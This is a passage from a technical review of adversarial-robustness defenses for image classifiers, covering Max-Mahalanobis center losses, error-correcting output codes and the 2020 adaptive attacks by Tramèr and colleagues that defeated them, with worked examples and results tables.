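so every two centers are C·√(2L/(L−1)) apart. With three classes the centers form an equilateral triangle, and with four a regular tetrahedron. The arrangement exists whenever the feature space has at least L−1 dimensions.

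Take three classes in the plane with C = 10 as an example, with the first center at (10, 0). Every pair of centers must have an inner product of −100/2 = −50, so the other two centers have a first coordinate of −5. The second center must have length 10, so its second coordinate can be √(100 − 25) = 8.66, which puts it at (−5, 8.66). The third center's second coordinate b must then satisfy 25 + 8.66b = −50, so b = −8.66. The three centers are 17.3 apart, which matches the formula. Pang and colleagues' algorithm does the same for any number of classes. It sets each new center's coordinates one at a time to get the right inner product with each earlier center, then puts the remaining length into a new coordinate.

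With ten classes and C = 10, any two centers have an inner product of −100/9, or about −11.1, and the angle between them is about 96 degrees. They are 10·√(20/9) ≈ 14.9 apart, a squared distance of about 222. Ten centers of the same length placed on ten separate axes would be 14.1 apart, a squared distance of 200, so the optimal arrangement increases the distance by only about 5%.

### The 2018 version: a softmax over distances

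The 2018 method, MMLDA (Max-Mahalanobis linear discriminant analysis), fixes the centers before training and trains only the layers below. It turns distances into probabilities with a softmax and minimizes the cross-entropy:

MMLDA loss = −log [ exp(−½‖f − μ_y‖²) / Σₗ exp(−½‖f − μₗ‖²) ]

As with LeNet-5's templates, the squared lengths cancel and leave a softmax over the weighted sums f·μₗ. MMLDA is therefore a linear output layer with fixed, evenly spread weights.

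MMLDA was 91.96% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, against 92.87% for an ordinary softmax network, but it did far better under attack. The budgets in the table are fractions of the full pixel range, so 0.04 is slightly above the usual 8/255.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Softmax, ε = 0.04 | MMLDA, ε = 0.04 | MMLDA, ε = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 20.0% | 91.3% | 89.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 5.5% | 91.2% | 89.7% |
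| Iterative FGSM toward the least likely class | 0.2% | 70.0% | 31.2% |

At ε = 0.20, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 51 out of 255, which anyone would notice, yet iterative FGSM lowered the MMLDA network's accuracy by only about two points. In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner's attack, with up to 10,000 steps for each setting of its trade-off constant, fooled the network on nearly every picture. The average change was 2.80 pixel levels (root mean square), against 0.67 for the softmax network. Pang and colleagues took the larger figure as confirmation of their theory, and the fourfold increase is a real difference under that attack. But iterative FGSM could change each pixel by 51 levels and still failed on nine pictures in ten, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness.

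They also reported that MMLDA beat adversarial training in almost every test. Their version of adversarial training was weaker than Mądry's because they crafted the adversarial examples on an already trained network and then fine-tuned the network on them.

### The MMC loss drops the softmax

Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu returned to the problem a year later with a larger group. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, kept the fixed centers but removed the softmax from training. Their Max-Mahalanobis center loss, or MMC loss, is half the squared distance to the center of the true class:

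MMC loss = ½‖f − μ_y‖²

At test time the network picks the class with the nearest center. Apart from the factor ½, the formula matches LeNet-5's simplest loss, with evenly spread centers in place of hand-drawn digits. It doesn't need an added cross-entropy term, because the centers are fixed and so can't collapse to a single point.

The three-class example shows how much the softmax matters. Suppose a picture belongs to the class centered at (10, 0).

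| Feature vector | MMLDA loss | MMC loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.0000006 | 40.5 |
| (10, 0), the center | about 10⁻⁶⁵ | 0 |
| (20, 0) | about 10⁻¹³⁰ | 50 |

The softmax loss is almost zero once the feature vector is a tenth of the way to its center, and the small remaining gradient pushes the vector past the center and outward. The MMC loss is zero only at the center.

Evenly spaced centers treat all classes as equally different, whereas LeNet-5's designers had deliberately placed similar characters close together. Pang and colleagues thought even spacing might work poorly for datasets with related classes. For CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, they proposed 20 widely spaced points for the groups, with five closer points around each. They also described a softer loss that lets each center move slightly from its preset position. They left experiments on both ideas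 for future work.

### The sample-density argument

Pang and colleagues' theory of why the MMC loss should make a network robust is based on how densely the training pictures fill the feature space. They define sample density as the number of training pictures per unit of volume in the thin region where the loss lies between some value ℓ and a slightly larger one.

For the MMC loss, this region is a shell around the class center with radius √(2ℓ). In Theorem 2, the density in a feature space of d dimensions is proportional to

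N_k · p_k(ℓ) / ℓ^((d−1)/2)

where N_k is the number of training pictures in class k and p_k(ℓ) describes how common the loss value ℓ is among them. As the loss falls, the shell shrinks, and the density rises steeply. (The exponent should be (d−2)/2, because the shell also gets thicker as its radius shrinks. In two dimensions, for instance, the area between the circles for ℓ and ℓ + 0.1 is the same for every ℓ. The difference hardly matters when d is large.)

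Theorem 1 covers softmax losses in which the logit of class i is −σᵢ‖f − μᵢ‖² + Bᵢ, so each class has its own center, scale σᵢ and bias Bᵢ. The sum over wrong classes makes the exact shape of the region awkward, so Pang and colleagues kept only the strongest wrong class, r. The region is then a shell around a point that depends on both classes, with squared radius

R² = B + log(e^ℓ − 1) / (σ_k − σ_r)

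where B is a constant for that pair of classes. The density is proportional to N_{k,r} · p_{k,r}(ℓ) / R^(d−1), where N_{k,r} counts only the pictures of class k whose strongest rival is r. If σ_k is smaller than σ_r, then R² grows without limit as the loss approaches zero, so the best-classified pictures spread out ever more thinly. If σ_k is larger, R² reaches zero while the loss is still positive, and the loss cannot fall any further.

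ImageNet has about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, an average of about 1,300 per class but only about 1.3 for each combination of a class and its strongest rival.

Theorem 1 requires the two scales to be different, but they are equal in ordinary softmax cross-entropy and in MMLDA. The region then lies between two parallel planes and extends infinitely. Pang and colleagues concluded in a remark that the loss does not explicitly control the density in this case. They added that feature vectors do not grow without bound in practice, because batch normalization layers keep rescaling the values.

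The argument that denser features make a network more robust relies on *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues. They proved that in a simple data model, robust classification can require far more training examples than standard classification, and they found a similar gap in experiments on image datasets. They suggested that this explains at least part of the difficulty of training robust networks. Pang and colleagues reasoned that CIFAR-10 may have too few images. Since they could not add more, they chose a loss that packs the existing ones closely together in feature space, so that each image would have many neighbors and the training data would be "locally sufficient" for robust learning.

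They offered this last step as an intuition, without a proof. Theorems 1 and 2 concern where training pictures end up, and neither limits how far a small change in the pixels can move a feature vector. The result of Schmidt and colleagues also supports the argument less than it seems to. They proved that the gap holds for every training algorithm and every type of model, and a loss function is part of the training algorithm, so no loss could close the gap in their data model. Photographs may be different, because *It Is All About Data*, a 2023 survey of how training data affects robustness, describes work in which the number of examples needed depends on the distribution of the data. The density argument could therefore still be true of real pictures, but someone would have to show it by experiment.

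### Results without adversarial training

Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 with each of six losses and attacked each version with PGD at 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. Besides the losses already described, they tested the large-margin Gaussian mixture loss, which also uses a softmax over distances and learns its centers during training. The attacks on the MMC networks used losses written for MMC.

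| Training loss | No attack | 10 steps, untargeted | 10 steps, targeted | 50 steps, untargeted | 50 steps, targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.7% | ≤ 1% | 3.6% | ≤ 1% |
| Cross-entropy + center loss | 92.8% | 4.4% | ≤ 1% | 4.3% | ≤ 1% |
| MMLDA | 92.4% | 16.5% | ≤ 1% | 9.7% | ≤ 1% |
| Large-margin Gaussian mixture | 92.5% | 19.8% | 37.6% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
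| MMC, random centers | 92.3% | 29.2% | 43.5% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| MMC | 92.7% | 36.0% | 48.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |

The results in the table are much weaker than those reported earlier. In its own paper, MMLDA kept more than 91% accuracy under iterative FGSM at a slightly larger perturbation budget. Here it kept 9.7% under an untargeted attack and at most 1% under a targeted one. The center loss improved on ordinary cross-entropy by less than a point, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had reported gains of 19 to 28 points under PGD. Part of the difference for the center loss may come from its weight, λ, which Agarwal and colleagues set much higher than Pang and colleagues, who followed the original settings.

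MMC did much better than all of these, lost almost no accuracy on unaltered pictures and, unlike adversarial training, added little to the training time. The gains carried over to a deeper network, ResNet-110, which kept 31.4% accuracy under the untargeted 50-step attack and 34.4% under the targeted one. On CIFAR-100 the smaller network kept 21.9% and 15.1%, against 7.4% and at most 1% for cross-entropy.

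To test how much center placement contributed, Pang and colleagues replaced the evenly spread centers with random points at the same distance from the origin. The random version kept 18.4% accuracy under the untargeted 50-step attack. They concluded that density alone brings most of the benefit and that optimal spacing adds the rest. The small effect of spacing isn't surprising, since two random centers of length 10 have an average squared distance of 200, compared with 222 for the optimal ones. But this experiment doesn't establish that density is the cause. Unlike the other networks, both MMC versions were also trained without softmax, which could make them harder to attack without making them more robust.

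Two of their tests involved no attacker. With random noise added to the pixels (standard deviation 0.05), MMC was 69.3% accurate and cross-entropy 52.0%. With random rotations of up to 30 degrees, the figures were 87.2% and 83.5%. These gains don't depend on the quality of any attack, so they are better evidence that MMC improved the features in some way. However, random noise is much easier to resist than a change chosen by an attacker.

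### The attacks Pang and colleagues wrote for MMC

Attacks on softmax networks usually maximize the cross-entropy, which is poorly suited to attacking a network trained without it. Pang and colleagues therefore wrote four attack losses for MMC in an appendix. For each one, the attacker changes the pixels to minimize the quantity on the right, where t is the attacker's target class and r is the strongest wrong class.

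| Attack | Plain version | Difference version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted | −½‖f − μ_y‖² | ½‖f − μ_r‖² − ½‖f − μ_y‖² |
| Targeted | ½‖f − μ_t‖² | ½‖f − μ_t‖² − ½‖f − μ_y‖² |

PGD and most of the other attacks used the plain versions, and only Carlini and Wagner's attack used the difference versions. According to the same appendix, the plain untargeted loss is best for lowering confidence in the true class, while the difference versions are best for causing a wrong answer. Robust accuracy depends on whether answers are wrong, so the PGD results in the table come from losses that Pang and colleagues did not consider the best for reducing it.

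In the three-class example, moving a feature vector from (10, 0) to (25, 0) raises the MMC loss from 0 to 112.5 without changing the prediction. Moving it just past (2.5, 4.33), halfway to the second center, raises the loss to only about 37.5 but changes the prediction to the second class. Against an RBF unit, FGSM can similarly use up its perturbation budget raising the loss without changing the prediction.

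The plain targeted loss doesn't have this problem, because a feature vector that reaches the target's center is certain to be misclassified. But the attacker must choose a target, and the appendix gives no rule for this. If the attack tried only one target per picture, it left eight wrong classes untested. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran a multi-targeted attack with essentially the same loss and cut MMC's accuracy to under 0.5%.

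Tramèr and colleagues also wrote that the MMC paper contained no analysis of adaptive attacks, which seems to conflict with its appendix. The published code, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, may explain the disagreement. It relies on a standard attack library that uses softmax cross-entropy, and according to the instructions, users should replace that loss by hand. Anyone who runs the commands without that change gets the ordinary softmax cross-entropy attack.

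Carlini and Wagner's attack, run with the difference losses, also suggested that PGD was missing adversarial examples. The smallest change that caused any wrong answer had an average Euclidean length of 0.17 for MMC, against 0.07 for cross-entropy and 0.63 for cross-entropy with adversarial training, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, ten times the MMC figure. The two measures are not interchangeable, though, because a short change can still exceed 8/255 on a few pixels.

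Pang and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that does not use the model's gradients. It makes many small random changes to the input and compares the resulting losses to estimate which direction to move in. The batch size is the number of random changes per estimate, so a larger batch makes the estimate more accurate and the attack stronger.

| SPSA batch size | Accuracy, untargeted | Accuracy, targeted |
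| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 57.0% | 69.0% |
| 4,096 | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| 8,192 | 37.0% | 49.0% |

With the largest batch, the results are close to those of 10-step PGD (36.0% and 48.7%). Pang and colleagues took this as evidence that MMC does not mask its gradients. The agreement suggests that the gradients of these losses were usable. But SPSA used the same plain losses as PGD, so it had the same weaknesses, and 50-step PGD had already brought accuracy well below both. The trend also shows that SPSA with the smallest batch is a weak test. Their main comparison under untargeted SPSA, where MMC scored 56.9% and cross-entropy 1.2%, used a batch size of 128.

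## 1995 to 2019: error-correcting output codes

The MMC loss assigns each class a fixed point in feature space. An error-correcting output code instead assigns each class a fixed string of bits, called a codeword, and the classifier predicts each bit separately. Engineers developed error-correcting codes for sending messages over noisy channels. If the codewords differ from one another in many positions, the receiver can identify the one sent even when a few bits arrive wrong.

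### One binary classifier per bit

Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, treated an input's class as a message and classifier errors as noise. Their scheme uses a code matrix with one row, or codeword, per class and one column per bit. For each column, they trained a binary classifier to separate the classes with a 1 from those with a 0. To classify a new input, they ran all the classifiers and picked the class whose codeword was nearest to the string of outputs. In their experiments, each classifier gave a probability that its bit was 1, and they measured distance by summing the absolute differences between these probabilities and the codeword's bits, so an unsure classifier had less influence on the choice.

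The choice of codewords matters a lot. One of their examples is a six-bit code for handwritten digits in which every column has a meaning, such as "contains a vertical line". The digit 4 is 110000 and the digit 5 is 110010, so a single mistake about whether the digit has a curve open to the left turns a 4 into a 5. The columns of their 15-bit code have no such meanings, but the same two digits differ in seven places:

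| Digit | Codeword |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 111010110010001 |
| 5 | 010011011100001 |

No two codewords in the 15-bit code are closer than this. To see how many mistakes a code can absorb, let d be the smallest Hamming distance between any two codewords, and suppose e classifiers are wrong. The output string is then e places from the correct codeword and at least d − e places from every other one. The correct class wins whenever e is smaller than d − e, so the code always corrects

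⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

wrong bits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 7, that is three. The usual one-hot code, which LeNet-5's designers had avoided under the name "1 of N", has d = 2 and corrects none. Codes exist in which any two codewords differ in at least half of their bits, and *Sensitive Error Correcting Output Codes* points out that at least a quarter of the classifiers must then be wrong to cause a wrong answer.

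Dietterich and Bakiri called the distance between codewords row separation. They also required column separation, because each column defines a learning problem. If two columns are identical, their classifiers learn the same task from the same data and make the same mistakes, so one hard input produces two wrong bits. Complementary columns, where every 0 in one is a 1 in the other, have the same problem, since most learning algorithms treat "cats against the rest" and "the rest against cats" as the same task. A constant column is useless because it gives every class the same bit. For k classes, this leaves at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 usable columns, which is 511 for ten classes, three for three classes and one for two classes.

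On ordinary data, decision trees with error-correcting codes were significantly more accurate than a single tree covering all classes on six of eight datasets. Neural networks with the codes significantly beat those with the one-hot code on three of five. In an English pronunciation task, decision trees with a code got 74.3% of the letters right, against 70.0% for a single tree and 68.6% for one tree per class. However, the columns of a good code are arbitrary groupings of classes, which are harder to learn. On a letter-recognition dataset, the trees for a 207-bit code had 332,383 leaves in total, compared with 2,353 for the single tree.

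Dietterich and Bakiri could not explain why the method worked, and they called this the key open problem. All the classifiers learned from the same examples with the same algorithm, so one would expect their errors to be highly correlated, and a code can't repair many simultaneous errors.

### From noise to an attacker

Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), replaced the noisy channel with an attacker. They acknowledged in a footnote that channel noise is random and an attacker's changes are not. This difference matters less than it seems to, because a code with minimum distance d corrects up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ wrong bits, whichever bits they are. But a code does not limit how many bits one small change to a picture can flip, so an attacker may flip more than the code can correct.

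Verma and Swami's first argument concerns the softmax rather than codes. With two classes, the softmax probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9 only when the two logits differ by less than 2.2. If one logit is plotted against the other, this uncertain region is a diagonal strip. It covers 21% of the square in which both logits lie between −10 and 10, but only 2% of the square from −100 to 100. They concluded that the softmax is "certain almost everywhere in logit space", so an attacker who moves the logits will probably reach a point where the model gives a confident answer.

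They proposed passing each logit through an S-shaped function, such as the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then dividing each result by the sum of the results. The table compares the two methods for an image of class 0 with initial logits (8, −8).

| Logits of classes 0 and 1 | Class 1, softmax | Class 1, logistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (8, −8), unaltered | 0.0000001 | 0.0003 |
| (8, 12), second logit raised | 0.98 | 0.50 |
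| (−12, −8), first logit lowered | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| (−8, 8), both changed | 0.9999999 | 0.9997 |

Under the softmax, an attacker can cause a confident error by raising one logit. Under the logistic version, raising one logit only makes the classifier unsure, so Verma and Swami argued that the attacker has to lower one logit and raise the other at the same time. The third row is an exception because when both logits are strongly negative, the logistic function is almost an exponential and the two methods give nearly the same answer. The added uncertainty is mostly in the quarter of the plane where both logits are positive.

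In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews of the paper, one reviewer did not see why the volume of the uncertain region should matter. A classifier's confidence depends on where the logits of actual inputs fall, and a large region may contain none of them. The reviewer also noted that adversarial examples exist even with two classes, where there are no interesting codes. By Dietterich and Bakiri's count, two classes allow only one usable column, so every additional bit repeats the same split of the classes.

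### Decoding by correlation

With a longer code, the network has one logit per code bit instead of one per class. Verma and Swami wrote the codewords with +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0, and used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) to squeeze each logit into the range from −1 to 1. The probability of class k is then

p(k) = max(σ(z)·C_k, 0) / Σᵢ max(σ(z)·Cᵢ, 0)

where C_k is the codeword of class k, z is the vector of logits, and σ now stands for the tanh. The dot product is large when the network's bits agree with the codeword, and the maximum with zero prevents negative probabilities.

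Suppose a four-bit code assigns the codewords (+1, −1, +1, −1) to cat, (+1, +1, −1, −1) to dog and (+1, −1, −1, +1) to truck. The four tanh outputs for one picture are 0.9, −0.8, 0.7 and −0.6.

- Cat: 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 3.0
- Dog: 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0
- Truck: 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.4

The scores add up to 3.4, so cat gets a probability of 0.88, truck 0.12 and dog 0. This code has d = 2, so it corrects no errors. If an attacker changes the third output from 0.7 to −0.7, the scores become 1.6 for cat, 1.4 for dog and 1.8 for truck, and the prediction changes to truck.

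If the outputs are all +1 or −1, their dot product with a codeword equals N − 2h, where N is the number of bits and h is the Hamming distance between them, so choosing the largest dot product is the same as choosing the nearest codeword. Apart from the tanh, the output layer is linear with fixed weights, like those of LeNet-5 and MMLDA. Its codewords are also class centers, restricted to the corners of a cube.

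### Plotkin's bound and the Hadamard code

A larger distance between codewords should force an attacker to change more logits. This should require larger changes to the pixels, assuming the logits are about equally sensitive to the pixels under every code. Verma and Swami said their tests on several datasets supported this assumption.

Plotkin's bound limits how far apart the codewords can be. With ten classes, a column separates the most pairs of classes when five classes have +1 and five have −1, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. Sixteen columns separate at most 16 × 25 = 400. There are 45 pairs of classes, so the average distance is at most 400/45 = 8.9, and the smallest distance cannot exceed the average. Since it is a whole number, it is at most 8. For M classes and N bits, the bound is

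d ≤ ⌊(N/2) · M/(M − 1)⌋

Pang and colleagues used the same averaging to derive their limit on how far apart class centers can be. Verma and Swami originally derived the bound as their own theorem, and the NeurIPS meta-review asked them to credit Plotkin. *Nearest-Neighbor ECOC with Application to All-Pairs Multiclass SVM* attributes an earlier version for output codes to Berger (1999).

If every pair of codewords differs in at least 8 bits, choosing the nearest codeword corrects up to three wrong bits. Four wrong bits can produce a tie if all four are among the eight in which the true class's codeword differs from a rival's.

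Hadamard matrices reach the bound for ten classes and 16 bits. These are square tables of +1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The standard construction starts from a single +1 and keeps doubling. To get the next matrix, write each row twice, then write each row again followed by its negative. Four doublings give 16 rows of 16 bits. Verma and Swami described taking the first ten rows as codewords. In the usual order of the CIFAR-10 classes, this gives:

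| Class | Bits 1–8 | Bits 9–16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | ++++++++ | ++++++++ |
| Automobile | +−+−+−+− | +−+−+−+− |
| Bird | ++−−++−− | ++−−++−− |
| Cat | +−−++−−+ | +−−++−−+ |
| Deer | ++++−−−− | ++++−−−− |
| Dog | +−+−−+−+ | +−+−−+−+ |
| Frog | ++−−−−++ | ++−−−−++ |
| Horse | +−−+−++− | +−−+−++− |
| Ship | ++++++++ | −−−−−−−− |
| Truck | +−+−+−+− | −+−+−+−+ |

Any two rows are at distance 8, so their dot product is zero. If the network outputs the cat codeword exactly, every other class has zero correlation with the output, and cat gets a probability of 1. Verma and Swami wanted this property so that the outputs would work as probabilities.

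### The columns of the 16-bit code

The rows are as far apart as they can be, but the columns are poor by Dietterich and Bakiri's standard. Bit 1 is +1 for every class, so its classifier has no classes to separate. Each of the first eight codewords is an eight-bit word written twice, so bits 1 and 9, bits 2 and 10, and so on agree on eight of the ten classes. For example, bit 2 separates airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from the rest, and bit 10 makes the same split with trucks in place of ships.

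An attacker can exploit the repetition. Cat and dog differ in bits 3 to 6 and again in bits 11 to 14. If a change to a cat picture that fools one classifier also fools its near-copy, flipping bits 3 and 4 also flips bits 11 and 12, which makes four wrong bits and a tie. Flipping a third bit and its copy changes the answer to dog. The eight differences then act as only four independent ones, and a code with d = 4 corrects only one error. The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the volume argument objected similarly to an example in the submitted draft that repeated a shorter code, asking why such a "trivial code" should help.

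If one follows the paper's description literally, the longer codes are worse because they repeat the same 16 bits. The first ten rows of the 32-row matrix are the ten codewords in the table, each written twice. In the 64-bit code, every bit appears four times. Verma and Swami left the correlations between columns for future work.

The code they released appears to fix part of this. A notebook by Nair (2023), *Error Correcting Output codes*, which links to their repository, builds the 16-bit code by first setting five of the first ten entries in the constant column to −1, with a comment that the column is otherwise not useful. It then shuffles the rows and columns with a fixed random seed and keeps ten rows.

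In the matrix that the notebook prints, the formerly constant column is −1 for four classes and +1 for six. Two codewords that differ in this column are now 9 apart, and the others are still 8 apart. But the shuffle left some columns nearly identical. The first and seventh bits agree on every class except the third and the ninth, and so do six other pairs of bits. For pictures from the other eight classes, 14 of the 16 bits therefore still form seven pairs with identical targets. Shuffling the rows helps more with longer codes, where ten randomly chosen rows are unlikely to leave any two columns identical.

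### Separate networks for groups of bits

When one network computes all the bits, an input that makes one bit wrong often makes others wrong too, and Verma and Swami noted that this shrinks the effective Hamming distance. Dietterich and Bakiri had left this problem open. To address it, Verma and Swami trained several networks with no shared weights, each computing a quarter of the bits. They thought this would also hinder attacks, because a gradient attack tends to find the change that affects many correlated logits at once.

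For the 16-bit code, this means four networks of four bits each. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, describe the design in general as groups of four bits that share their early layers. But the parameter counts Verma and Swami report suggest that longer codes did not use more networks. Their CIFAR-10 totals for the 16-, 32- and 64-bit codes all fit four networks of 500,864 parameters plus 19,625 for each code bit. Each network in the 64-bit version therefore predicted 16 bits that shared most of their layers.

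### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Verma and Swami added their changes one at a time. Logistic is a single network with one-hot codewords and logistic decoding. Tanh16 is a single network with the 16-bit Hadamard code. LogisticEns10 splits a one-hot code between two networks. The TanhEns models combine a Hadamard code with four networks, and the number in each name is the code length. None of these models uses adversarial training, unlike the comparison model, which is Mądry and colleagues' network.

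In the tables, PGD perturbations are limited to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of random-noise images to which the model assigns a top probability below 0.9, so higher is better.

| CIFAR-10 model | Parameters | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Unsure on noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 775,818 | 86.4% | 7.0% | 8% | 40.4% |
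| Logistic | 775,818 | 86.5% | 6.0% | 14% | 49.2% |
| Tanh16 | 776,208 | 86.6% | 9.9% | 8% | 70.0% |
| LogisticEns10 | 1,197,978 | 87.7% | 10.0% | 24% | 49.5% |
| TanhEns16 | 2,317,456 | 88.8% | 51.5% | 76% | 99.9% |
| TanhEns32 | 2,631,456 | 89.1% | 57.4% | 78% | 98.9% |
| TanhEns64 | 3,259,456 | 89.6% | 60.1% | 76% | 100% |
| Mądry | 45,901,914 | 87.1% | 47.0% | 8% | 98.1% |

| MNIST model | Parameters | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Unsure on noise |
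| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 330,570 | 99.18% | 8.2% | 54% | 27.0% |
| Logistic | 330,570 | 99.33% | 9.3% | 66% | 68.4% |
| Tanh16 | 330,960 | 99.31% | 42.1% | 79% | 67.3% |
| LogisticEns10 | 205,130 | 99.33% | 38.2% | 88% | 90.5% |
| TanhEns16 | 401,168 | 99.48% | 92.9% | 100% | 98.8% |
| TanhEns32 | 437,536 | 99.51% | 89.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Mądry | 3,274,634 | 98.53% | 92.5% | 84% | 35.1% |

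Under PGD, TanhEns32 kept 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about ten points more than Mądry's network, with one seventeenth of the parameters, no adversarial training and higher accuracy on unaltered images. If these figures were right, the result would have been remarkable. NeurIPS reviewers had asked for CIFAR-10 results and stronger attacks, and Verma and Swami added the distributionally adversarial attack, which was at or near the top of the public leaderboards for attacks on Mądry's networks. TanhEns32 kept 53.9% accuracy against this attack, and Mądry's network kept 44.7%. Two reviewers raised their scores.

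On CIFAR-10, however, none of the three ideas did much alone. Logistic decoding lowered accuracy under PGD by a point. Accuracy was 9.9% with the Hadamard code in a single network and 10.0% with separate networks and a one-hot code, but 51.5% with the Hadamard code and separate networks together. This is consistent with Verma and Swami's theory, since distance between codewords only helps if the bits fail separately. But the jump of more than 40 points could also come from the attack failing when both are present, and these results can't distinguish the two explanations.

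The Carlini–Wagner figures are more troubling. On MNIST, that attack did not fool TanhEns16 or TanhEns32 on any picture. Because the attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change a picture, this means that the search failed, and it probably failed on most CIFAR-10 pictures too. The 8% for Mądry's network does not show that the network is weak, because the attack can make larger changes than those the network was trained against.

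The random-noise results don't depend on an attacker, and they are good evidence that the coded networks avoid the softmax's overconfidence on meaningless inputs, as the shallow RBF network had in 2014. But a network can avoid it without a code. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network has an ordinary softmax output and gave low-confidence predictions on 98.1% of the noise images, although his MNIST network did so on only 35.1%. On real CIFAR-10 images with milder noise added (up to 0.1 per pixel value), TanhEns32 was 86.9% accurate, the softmax network 81.5% and Mądry's network 85.6%.

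*The Effect of Error Correcting Output Codes and Learnable Output Codes* (Shaikh, 2021), a student thesis at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, independently implemented these networks and found similar accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, with 55% for TanhEns16 and 59% for TanhEns32. The single-network Tanh16 reached 34%, much higher than Verma and Swami reported. Shaikh trained each code bit with its own hinge loss and added random noise to the training images. The thesis also let the network learn its own 16-bit codewords, which lowered accuracy under PGD to 13%. Shaikh used the same kinds of attack as Verma and Swami, so the agreement shows that others could train such networks, but not that the attacks were strong enough.

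### The case against gradient masking

Verma and Swami gave two main reasons for thinking that their networks did not simply mask gradients. The first was that they had changed only how the network encodes its output and had otherwise used standard convolutional and fully connected layers. The layers were indeed standard, but defensive distillation had also used a standard architecture, and its gradients vanished at the softmax.

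Verma and Swami also based their claim of genuine robustness on a plot of accuracy against the perturbation budget, made with 200 test images. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply around ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image the same gray, and they called the fall to near zero "crucial evidence" that the robustness was genuine. Their networks also beat Mądry's by a wide margin at budgets larger than those used to train his, which they took as a sign that the robustness was not tied to one attack strength.

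Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same plot, which showed accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. A perturbation that large can turn every image the same gray, so with ten equally common classes no classifier should score above about 10%. The attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples. In 2020 they cut TanhEns32's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57% to under 5% without increasing the perturbation budget.

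## 2020: the attacks that defeated class-center and coded outputs

The attack on TanhEns32 was one of thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues published together. They picked defenses that had passed peer review at one of three leading machine-learning conferences and that each illustrated a clear idea. Almost all of the original papers had already reported adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues found much stronger ones against every defense. They told the designers before publishing. One team did not reply, and the others all acknowledged that the attacks worked.

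Tramèr and colleagues used PGD, the margin loss and other existing tools rather than new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They concluded that the problem with evaluations was how they were carried out. They chose the MMC loss to represent defenses that replace the training loss, and the error-correcting codes to represent defenses that combine several networks.

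### Logits of 0 and −200

An MMC network has no ordinary logits, but the negative distances from the feature vector to each class center can serve as logits for a standard attack. Tramèr and colleagues began by examining these values and found them extremely abnormal, with the largest usually near 0 and the others near −200.

The geometry of the centers predicts this. With ten classes and centers of length 10, any two centers are a squared distance of about 222 apart. A feature vector exactly at its own center therefore has one logit of 0 and nine of −222. If the vector falls 10% short of its center, the logits are −1 and −201. (Tramèr and colleagues wrote the logits as plain distances, but those would be only about −15, so the values they saw must be squared distances.)

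A softmax over these logits gives each wrong class a probability of about e⁻²²², or 3 × 10⁻⁹⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero and rounds the true class's probability to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then exactly zero for every pixel, and PGD does not change its starting image.

The cross-entropy stays flat, giving the attack no direction, until the feature vector has moved more than a quarter of the way to the wrong center. On the straight line between two centers, the gap between their logits shrinks steadily from 222 to 0 at the halfway point, and the softmax gives the wrong class a nonzero probability only when the gap falls below about 103.

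Defensive distillation also produced stretched logits, and dividing them by a constant was enough to break that defense. Tramèr and colleagues tried the same on MMC, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 24% to 18%. They took even this small drop as a warning, because rescaling the logits doesn't change the classifier's decisions and shouldn't make it easier to attack.

They did not explain why the division helped so little, but the geometry suggests a possible reason. With the logits divided by 100, a picture at its class center gets a probability of about 51% for its own class and 5.5% for each of the nine others. The gradient is now usable, but it pulls equally toward all nine wrong centers. Because the ten centers sum to zero, these pulls combine to point straight at the origin, where all ten classes tie. An attack that follows this gradient starts in a poor direction, because the origin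 is 10 units away, while the boundary with any single wrong class is only 7.5 units away.

### Aiming at one wrong center at a time

Since an MMC network picks the class with the nearest center, Tramèr and colleagues dropped the softmax and had PGD minimize the squared distance to one wrong center:

L = ‖f − μₜ‖²

Here f is the feature vector and μₜ is the center of the target class t. A multi-targeted attack with this loss cut accuracy to under 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

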